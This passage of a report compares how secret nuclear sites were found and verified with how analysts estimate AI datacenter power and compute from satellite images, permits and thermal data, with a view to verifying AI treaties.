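The IAEA took several more years to conclude, in 2011, that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes one of the inconsistencies that counted against Syria. Its atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

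### Sites that everyone missed

Iraq spent much of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that shoot a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then dropped the method as wasteful and published much of the science. Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it. Satellites could photograph the halls at Tarmiya, but nobody looking at the pictures was thinking of calutrons, and the power line that might have suggested them was buried.

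IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the secret programme, and Baker notes that part of it operated in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A defector described the calutrons, and in June inspectors photographed some of them on trucks leaving a military site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

American intelligence failed to detect India's preparations for its May 1998 nuclear tests, even though the site was already known. In 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations there, at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador raised the evidence with Indian officials, and India held off. In 1998 Indian engineers did much of the work at night, returned vehicles to their usual places by morning, and planned around satellite passes. Washington learned of the first tests when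 India announced them. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral, blamed weak human intelligence, poor use of satellites, and the assumption that India's new government would not do what it had promised voters.

Satellites worked in 1995 partly because India wasn't yet hiding from them, and showing India the evidence probably taught its engineers what to conceal. The National Security Archive nevertheless considers Dimona the worse failure because American analysts misread many pieces of evidence over several years.

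The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon was the easiest of these buildings to photograph. It stood in the middle of North Korea's best-known nuclear complex, which analysts had studied in images for decades. North Korea had even announced in 2009 that it was working on enrichment. But no outside analyst had publicly identified the hall before November 2010, when Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was taken inside by his hosts and told that it held 2,000 centrifuges. He was astonished by how modern it looked. IAEA inspectors had left the complex only 19 months earlier, and North Korea could hardly have equipped the hall so quickly without practising elsewhere first, so there was probably another site that nobody had found.

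### False and disputed alarms

In 1998 American satellites photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon. Intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or reprocessing plant. After months of negotiation, while Washington was sending large amounts of food aid, North Korea agreed to let an American team in. The team arrived in May 1999 and found a large network of empty tunnels, which the State Department judged unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. The analysts were right that there was a large excavation but wrong about its purpose, and checking their suspicion took most of a year.

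The American and British governments made a much more damaging mistake over Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Satellite images showed new and rebuilt structures at old nuclear sites, Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could have been for centrifuges, and documents appeared to show that it was seeking uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the United Nations Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of nuclear activity in the buildings seen in the images. The tubes were most likely for rockets, and the Niger documents were forgeries. After the invasion, an American-led search team confirmed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

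Analysts already believed Iraq was hiding a programme when they interpreted the images, the tubes and the documents, so the same mistake affected all three.

In 2018 reporters and independent analysts identified a large building at Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, as a secret centrifuge plant. American intelligence had apparently suspected this for years. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's head of safeguards, argued on 38 North in 2020 that the building looked more like a workshop making centrifuge parts. Both sides had years of satellite images of the roof, fence and car park, but the images didn't settle the question. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a hall of centrifuges. The IAEA found the photographs consistent with the structure of the Kangson building, and most analysts now accept that it is an enrichment plant.

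### Why the silos were different

China's missile silos are the best evidence that satellites can find sites people haven't already reported. The television video that started the search showed only the training area, so analysts had to find the three new fields in satellite images of northern China. Korda writes that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds. The 320 silos were more than double the number Russia had in operation.

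It helped that each field contained around a hundred silos, a few kilometres apart in a regular grid. Suppose that an analyst skimming coarse images has only a one in five chance of noticing any particular dome. With a single dome, the search fails 80% of the time. With 120 domes, the chance of missing every one is

0.8¹²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²,

or about two in a trillion. This exaggerates the advantage, because an analyst who is tired or skips part of the map may miss many domes together. Still, noticing one dome is enough, since the analyst will then look at the ground around it and see the grid.

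The domes looked like nothing else nearby and were large enough to appear in Planet's cheap daily images. Searchers don't have to work out what a silo field is for, as they do with a plain industrial hall. China had less reason to hide silos than a state has to hide an illegal enrichment plant, because silos deter an enemy only if the enemy knows they exist. The domes hid what was in each hole, but China made no serious effort to hide the fields themselves.

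American agencies probably knew of the fields before open-source analysts found them, from their own satellites or some other source. Strategic Command responded at the time that the public was discovering what the command had been saying about China all along.

A centrifuge plant, a single plain building that its owner wants nobody to notice, offers a search almost none of these advantages.

### Do people find and satellites confirm?

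| Case | First known tip | What imagery added | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, 1960 | Company employee in July 1960; possibly U-2 photographs in 1958 | Ground photographs of the dome; U-2 role uncertain | Gomberg's visit and the French admission; reprocessing stayed in doubt for years |
| Kalahari, 1977 | Soviet satellite, or the spy Gerhardt | Evidence of a test site | Probably Gerhardt on the ground; South Africa's admission in 1993 |
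| Natanz, 2002 | Iranian opposition group, perhaps using another country's intelligence | Underground halls that suggested enrichment | IAEA visit, February 2003 |
| Fordow, 2009 | Undisclosed intelligence sources | Tunnels and earthworks | Iran's letter and IAEA inspection |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Reports of Syrian and North Korean cooperation | An unexplained building; later, its construction history | Photographs taken inside |
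| Iraq's calutrons, 1991 | Defector, after the war | Little before the war | Inspectors' photographs |
| India's tests, 1998 | None in time | Too little to give a warning | India's announcement |
| Yongbyon centrifuges, 2010 | North Korean statements, then Hecker's hosts | Little before the visit | Hecker's visit |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | Satellite images of digging | The basis of the false alarm | American inspection |
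| Iraq, 2002–03 | Images, purchases and documents | New buildings, wrongly suspected | IAEA inspections and the post-war search |
| Kangson, 2018 | American intelligence, original source unknown | Location and years of inconclusive images | North Korean photographs, 2024 |
| Chinese silos, 2021 | Television video of a training area | The discovery itself | The images; Strategic Command agreed |

The table contains eight real nuclear sites that a state was trying to keep secret: the first six listed, the Yongbyon hall and Kangson. People gave the first tip about four of them, if Brugioni's account of Dimona is wrong. Kalahari is the only one where the first tip may well have come from a satellite. Governments have released too little about Fordow, Al Kibar and Kangson to show which came first, although the search of images for Al Kibar followed reports about North Korea. The record therefore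 moderately supports the claim that people find secret sites.

Satellite images only partly confirmed secret nuclear sites. They showed that something was at Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar, and roughly how big it was, but someone had to go inside or obtain pictures from inside to establish its purpose. Images came closest to showing the purpose by themselves at the Kalahari site and the silo fields, because a shaft in the desert or a grid of domes has few innocent explanations.

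Being first does not make human sources more reliable. The opposition group that was right about Natanz in 2002 was probably wrong about a building in Tehran in 2015. Before the Iraq war, an informant known as Curveball persuaded American intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and he later admitted making them up. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, expects such inventions to get easier because language models can supply plausible names, documents and answers. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, still thinks human sources will become more valuable, because governments gain less of an advantage from sharp satellite images now that almost anyone can buy them.

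The two kinds of source also depend on each other. At Dimona, Gomberg's suspicions were vague until he saw the photographs, and the photographs were more convincing once a nuclear engineer had said what the Israelis were training people to do. In the case of Al Kibar, American analysts needed reports about North Korea to search the right region, satellite images to find the building, and photographs from inside to understand it.

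### A biased sample

All of this evidence comes from cases that became public, which can make images seem more or less important than they were. A government with a spy in a foreign nuclear programme can publish a satellite image of the site without exposing the spy, so images may get credit for finds that people made. But governments also hide what their cameras can do, as the missing U-2 material on Dimona may show.

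Inspections, admissions and bombings are hard to keep secret, but the tip that started an investigation can stay classified for decades. The finding that people established what most sites were for is therefore firmer than the finding that people gave the first clue.

The sample also leaves out sites that are still secret. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few of them. First, states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which a secret arsenal does little to provide, so successful programmes tend to become known. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Second, new leaders, or leaders with new incentives, sometimes reveal secret programmes, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

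Both reasons are sound for finished arsenals, but they do little to rule out a programme that a state abandoned early or has not yet completed, since a government gains no prestige from an unfinished bomb and may expect punishment for it. Revelations after a change of leadership also come from insiders, so they increase the share of human sources in the public record.

### How inspectors did

Baker reviewed the wider record of nuclear verification, including inspections, arms-reduction treaties and test bans, for lessons about AI agreements. His main finding is that the strongest widely used system in each area has had no known major failure. For the IAEA, that system combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Additional Protocol. The first requires a state to declare its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the accounts. The second requires the state to report more activities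 and lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was checking only what they declared, and the IAEA didn't notice. Negotiators had not designed the system to find such sites. Experts have since suggested that the negotiators assumed intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most states couldn't build a complete set of plants, and that no government would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Baker points out that the experts give little evidence for these explanations. Iraq's secret program did disprove the assumption about intelligence agencies, and governments responded by creating the Additional Protocol in the 1990s.

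The original system worked within the limits of its design. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for one bomb, from a plant the IAEA was inspecting under a comprehensive agreement. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 treaty under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to make them. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before its first test. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties, but Baker notes that all were discovered or gave up before they succeeded.

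Baker's verdict on the stronger system rests on very few attempts to cheat. As of 2023, he knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material under an Additional Protocol. The closest case was Iran, where inspectors followed up suspicions, some of them from other governments, and at three sites found traces of uranium that Iran had trouble explaining. Suppose there had been three serious attempts and the system had caught them all. A system that catches only half of all attempts would also catch all three one time in eight. Baker acknowledges that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested. The small number of known attempts might also mean that the system deters cheating, or that some cheating is still secret.

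The IAEA also depends on outsiders for leads. Baker concludes that voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared plants. The agency's own analysis helps, but it has no independent way to search a country as thoroughly as it checks declared sites. It is also slow to rule out undeclared nuclear activities. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had any. Most of those states were probably hiding nothing, but the IAEA could not yet say so.

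Baker compares an efficient search to pooled disease testing, which tests samples from many people together and retests individuals only when their pool is positive. Intelligence tips and satellite images flag places to check, and inspectors check them. In Iraq the flagging failed, and inspectors worked for years beside a secret programme without finding it because nobody had given them a reason to look there.

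Baker is cautiously optimistic that this record can be applied to AI. He thinks governments could verify limits on training large models if chips had built-in mechanisms, such as tamper-evident activity logs, that inspectors could check without seeing private data. States might have to disclose where their datacenters are, but nearly all of them already disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they based their missiles. He also recommends starting early with a limited verification system whose powers can grow, because all the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones. But his proposal relies mainly on inspectors reaching the chips, and the worst failures of nuclear verification happened in buildings that inspectors didn't know they needed to visit.

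## How do analysts measure an AI datacenter from above?

Analysts who measure AI datacenters usually start from a site that a company has announced or a local authority has permitted, so they avoid the problem that defeated inspectors in Iraq, who didn't know which buildings to visit. From satellite images, analysts can estimate fairly well how much power a site could use. They can estimate its computing capacity much less accurately, because that depends on which chips are inside.

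### Locating the site

Epoch AI, which has published its method in detail, finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and its own earlier list of computing clusters, which already included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It finds some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across an Amazon datacenter and a Microsoft one. This is about as close as the method comes to discovery, and it happened where the researchers already expected datacenters.

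When the researchers know only the town or county, as they did in Mississippi, they scan images of the area for large buildings that have cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory. If the scan fails, they use AI tools to search for documents that give an address.

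American datacenters produce many such documents. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site during a power cut, so their combined power is a rough measure of the site's size. Some install far fewer, though, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest sites.

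Once they have the location, the researchers date the construction from free Sentinel-2 images and buy sharp ones to examine the cooling equipment.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to match the power of its computers fairly closely. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group relies on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

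Two kinds of cooling unit are common. An air-cooled chiller is a metal box with a grid of small fans on top; each one at Abilene has 24. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has fewer, much larger fans. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends strongly on features that are visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's footprint. Its model turns these features into a capacity for each unit, and then

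IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. To estimate the whole site's power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

At one building of Google's datacenter in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. Since the cooling overhead lies somewhere between 1 and 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, each three gallons a minute carries away about 4.4 kW of heat, so the permit implies

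144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW,

within 1% of the estimate from the image. The match is impressive, but both figures describe what the towers could do, and neither measures the heat they actually remove. A site with spare towers, or with half its chips still to arrive, would look bigger than it is.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had only another figure to compare, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The model is probably a little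 less accurate than these figures suggest, because the researchers adjusted it to fit the reference sites after finding larger errors.

Counting fans only helps if the analyst knows what kind of unit they belong to. The researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that was far too much for a building of its size, but they might not have noticed an error of 50%.

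The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. A single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The gap may be serious, since Amazon owns the second most powerful site in Epoch AI's database. The researchers expect the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

### From megawatts to chips

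The next step divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server, network and storage:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × overhead).

For recent Nvidia servers, the overhead is about 1.74. Analysts multiply the number of chips by the speed of each to get the site's total computing power. They then divide that by the speed of an H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, to get H100-equivalents.

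Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from the datacenter's owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company has been buying and allows three months between sale and use. For example, it assumes a Microsoft datacenter running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than an error in the cooling model. The figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* work out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figures in its *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a Chinese site with Huawei's less efficient chips, work out to about 480. An analyst who finds an undeclared datacenter may not know who owns it. If the site has 170 MW of IT power, it could have 81,000 H100-equivalents with chips like Huawei's or 210,000 with chips like Abilene's. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of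 1.4 either way, the range grows to between 58,000 and 294,000.

### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is a campus of eight similar buildings. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. As of 1 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the campus's IT power at 824 MW and its computing power at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

Each building has 103 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates the chips at about 1.2 kW each, or about 2.1 kW after multiplying by an overhead factor of 1.74, so one building can power roughly 49,000 of them. Each chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. One building therefore has the computing power of a little over 120,000 H100s, close to the published figure of 127,000.

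Crusoe had reported the 103 MW figure, so analysts did not need satellite images to find it and used them as a check. Oracle supported the figure in September 2026, when it told investors that six of the buildings came to 618 MW, an average of 103 MW each. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

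The images contributed more to the dates:

| Estimated date | What the images showed | What other sources added | IT power running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 finished, with cars parked neatly outside; construction equipment still at Building 2 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 looked finished by mid-January | A state filing gave the expected completion date | 206 MW |
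| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March | Oracle said in April that 200 MW was running | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 had roofs by July | Oracle said it had delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 had roofs by July | None | 824 MW |

In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above. The main hint that they weren't fully running was that fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was running, which could only refer to two buildings. An analyst using only images could easily have counted Buildings 3 and 4 as running two months too early.

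Nobody has confirmed the last pair. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and it estimated Building 8's start date from the time Building 3 then took to start running, which it put at seven months. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting on 23 May, nearly eight months later, which would move Building 8's start to mid-November. The difference of a few weeks hardly matters, but a quarter of the site's estimated computing power depends on this inference.

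Colossus 2 in Memphis offers a stricter check because its current owner, SpaceX, later published figures in its IPO filing. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there on 22 August 2025, and an image from 8 September showed 121, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Both put the cooling capacity at about 200 MW. SpaceX reported that the first cluster had about 110,000 processors and used 210 MW. Epoch AI takes that to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for other equipment, which makes 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers was therefore about 16% low, or less if workers installed more chillers before the cluster started that October. The test wasn't blind, because Elon Musk had already posted about the number of chips.

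Images can also contradict a company's claims. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that satellite images suggested 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, despite claims that the site had reached 1 GW. By late November Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 1,246 MW, so the claim was months premature.

### Reading the images by eye

The Federation of American Scientists published its 2026 guide partly because Epoch AI had explained its calculations but not how to read the images. The analyst who wrote the guide had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not an independent test of the method.

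Most of the features analysts look for are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres. A datacenter hall tends to be the largest building in the area and to have a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses do too, but a building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Backup generators and chillers both look like rows of boxes, and analysts need sharper images to tell them apart by the small fans on the chillers. An American substation is usually an open concrete yard full of metal frames. In the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors, out of the heat, so not seeing one there proves little.

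The guide also follows the construction of a 100 MW datacenter in the emirate of Ajman. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows fresh digging. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. The guide acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". However, the company had also moved the completion date for its first phase from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, which fits the slower progress in the images.

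At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists found a second substation of roughly the same size in the images and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plans. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. With a range that wide, analysts could detect only a gross exaggeration of capacity.

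Overhead pictures also helped people check whether xAI was keeping to its permits. Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that cameras can't see chips, but it thinks images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity, and that images taken before the roof goes on can show the floor layout for server racks. The evidence from Abilene partly supports both sides. Analysts could make a reasonable estimate of power from the cooling equipment there, but the precise figure and the identity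 of the chips came from statements by Crusoe and Oracle.

The Federation is much less hopeful about finding unknown datacenters. It considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to the task, because even very large datacenters may look too generic, and it considers automated search mostly an idea so far.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Permits and company statements are harder to get in China, so Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, relied more heavily on images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Huawei had publicly announced the campus, and workers began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

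The campus has three zones, and the researchers included only the two with the dense cooling that AI chips need. They looked for signs that each building was in use. A satellite camera records the colours of an image a moment apart, so a fan has coloured fringes if it is spinning. In June 2025 some fans on the first building had these fringes, and the following March there was vapour above some of its towers. By then another building had its towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. The researchers did not count it as running until May, when an image showed fringes on its fans and cars parked in front.

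On this evidence, three buildings were running by August 2026, with 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers inferred the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales. Xataka reports the result as 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It counts each 910C as 76% of an H100, so the 910Cs alone account for about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

According to Xataka, the researchers estimated a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings, including one that wasn't yet running, and could check this against the substation, which can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. The 286 MW probably includes cooling and other overheads, because Epoch AI puts the IT power of the same four buildings at 216 MW. These comparisons make the power estimate credible. The researchers had no similar way to confirm the chips, because Huawei has published no equivalent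 of SpaceX's filing.

The researchers still relied partly on official information. They expected the fourth building to start running in late December because it had passed a completion step in September, according to a local government notice. They also multiplied each building's chip capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than their neighbours. If they were completely full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 107,000.

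El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that the local authorities in Horinger, where Huawei has its campus, count 62 datacenter projects at various stages. Official documents put the area's AI computing at 146,000 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), but Epoch AI estimates 160,000 for Huawei's campus alone. The most likely explanation is that the official total counts 16-bit operations and Epoch AI's estimate counts 8-bit ones, which chips typically perform about twice as fast. Measured in 16-bit operations, Huawei's campus would have about 80,000 petaflops, a little over half of the area's total. That is plausible for a campus of its size, but an analyst can't use the official figure as a check without knowing how the authorities counted.

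The estimates are even less certain when it is unclear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's 910C chips. It describes the chips as only "possibly" ByteDance's. If the chips were as efficient as Abilene's, the same power would support about 270,000 H100-equivalents.

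Horinger, China's largest known Huawei site, is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, using an earlier estimate for Colossus 2. The late-November estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 would lower that to about 5.5%. Either way, the gap is far larger than any plausible error in counting fans or guessing the type of chip.

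### How much of the world's AI computing this covers

When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites. These had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. The estimated share rose to 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By late November the database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, and on 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46%.

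Coverage tripled in 13 months mostly because the researchers studied more sites, and many of the missing sites may be just as visible as those already studied. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. It can't say exactly how much is missing because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales, so the range around the 46% figure is wide.

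Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one datacenter if they share an owner or operator and stand within about 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them. A datacenter in the database is therefore not always a single cluster. Enforcing a limit on the size of training clusters would require knowing which buildings are connected and who is renting the chips, which companies often keep secret.

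Abilene, Colossus 2, Ajman and Horinger were public projects before these analysts measured them, so the measurements did not test whether outsiders would notice a hidden datacenter.

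## Do heat and electricity use show that a site is running?

Heat can show that a large reactor or datacenter is running if analysts know where it is and the sky is clear. Electricity use can also show this, but usually only to someone with access to the utility's records. Both are much weaker evidence about small sites. Analysts need this evidence because a finished building may stand idle. At Abilene, two buildings looked complete in March 2026, about two months before they are thought to have started running.

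### What a thermal image records

A thermal image gives the temperature of the surfaces the camera can see, which can be very different from the air temperature, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses. Most of a datacenter's heat leaves in air or water vapour. Researchers at Arizona State University drove temperature sensors around datacenters near Phoenix in 2025 and found that the cooling units blew out air 8 to 14°C warmer than the surroundings, according to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*. A satellite would record the warm casings, pipes and roofs but miss most of the warmth in the air, because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use.

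Larger pixels make that warmth harder to see because they average it with the cooler ground nearby. Suppose a bank of cooling units covers 1,000 square metres and is 20°C warmer than the ground around it. A Landsat thermal pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the units raise its average temperature by about 2°C. In a pixel 500 metres wide, they raise it by less than 0.1°C. With 3.5-metre pixels, the units fill about 80 pixels, nearly all of which show the full 20°C difference.

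Thick clouds completely block a thermal sensor's view of the ground. Their droplets and ice crystals absorb the ground's radiation and emit their own, so the sensor records the temperature of the cloud top, as *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains. Thin cloud is more misleading because the pixel still looks usable even though the ground appears cooler than it is.

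Sunshine can make an idle site look active. Landsat usually passes over in mid-morning, when a roof can be 20°C warmer than nearby grass whether or not anything is running underneath. Images taken before dawn are much better for telling whether a site is running, because the roof has cooled by then but a working chiller is still warm.

The cooling method also affects how hot a site looks. Air-cooled chillers have hot metal coils that a high-resolution thermal camera can pick out. Cooling towers evaporate water, so their surfaces stay closer to air temperature and the site looks cooler, but they need a large water supply and may produce a visible plume. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100 MW site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3,500 tonnes a day.

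SatVu, a British company that sells 3.5-metre thermal images, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can show when a datacenter goes live, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which substations and chillers are under load. The resolution makes both claims plausible. The company also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which can't be literally true of an infrared camera.

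SatVu had no working satellite when it published that promise in January 2026. Its first, HotSat-1, had failed about six months into its mission, and its second, HotSat-2, did not launch until that March, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. HotSat-1 must therefore have recorded the Rockdale bitcoin image in 2023, two years before SatVu released it.

HotSat-2 has since photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products made from domestic crude. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) came out ten days after the announcement, so this was not a public prediction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) points out that the camera records shorter infrared wavelengths than the sensors used to measure sea temperature. An analyst can probably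 trust it to show that one chiller is hotter than its neighbour, but should be more careful about exact temperatures. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, so surveying a million square kilometres would take 62,500 images. For now, sharp thermal imaging is a way to check known sites rather than search for new ones.

### Warm water at Yongbyon

Analysts track the heat from two reactors at North Korea's Yongbyon complex. The older one produces up to about 25 MW of heat, enough to make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Outside estimates put the newer one, an experimental light-water reactor, at about 100 MW.

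Vapour from the older reactor's cooling tower used to make it easy to tell when the reactor was running. North Korea blew up the tower in June 2008, during disarmament talks. When it restarted the reactor in 2013, it used river water for cooling instead. That August, a satellite photographed steam rising from a building beside the reactor, near the turbines, and outside analysts took this as an early sign of the restart.

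Since then the main clue has been the water that the reactor returns to the river. The warming of that water is

temperature rise = heat / (4.2 MJ per cubic metre per °C × flow).

At 25 MW and a flow of one cubic metre a second, the water comes out about 6°C warmer than it went in. Once it has mixed with 20 times as much river water, the difference is only 0.3°C. Analysts therefore need to look close to the outlet, where a 100-metre pixel would probably include some of the riverbank. Warm water from big power stations is far easier to detect. Teague and his co-authors cite a study that used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant generates 5,900 MW of electricity and releases several hundred times as much waste heat as the older Yongbyon reactor.

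Ordinary photographs help in winter, because warm water from a site can keep a patch of river from freezing. Snow melting early on one roof is also a clue, but it shows only that the building is warm, and workers may heat a reactor hall during repairs.

In October 2023 the IAEA observed a strong flow of water from the newer reactor's cooling system. This didn't show that the reactor was on, because testing the pumps would produce the same flow. By December the water was warm. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this was consistent with the reactor having started a chain reaction, but that the agency couldn't confirm it without access to the site.

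Stanford researchers who tested high-resolution thermal images in 2023 and 2024 reported a similar finding. In the announcement for Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), they describe a "confirmation" that a dormant North Korean reactor was now "likely operational". They don't name the reactor, but the dates fit the newer one. "Likely" is more accurate than "confirmation" because a thermal image shows that something is warm, and analysts have to infer the cause.

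Changes over time are often more useful than any one image. In 2024 the older reactor stopped for about 60 days, which the IAEA judged long enough to replace its fuel. Such a stop shows up quickly because, a day after shutdown, the fuel gives off less than 1% of the reactor's full heat. Estimating plutonium production is harder because a reactor at half power also discharges warm water, and analysts would need to know the water's flow rate to distinguish it from a reactor at full power.

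A running reactor also emits neutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so no building could hide them. In *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) considered whether neutrino detectors could find or monitor a reactor without its owner's cooperation. They ruled this out because neutrinos pass through detectors almost as easily as through walls, so a useful detector would have to be too large, stand too close and collect data for too long. Some of the experts they interviewed were interested in using detectors under future agreements in which the owner allows them.

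### Measuring a datacenter's heat from orbit

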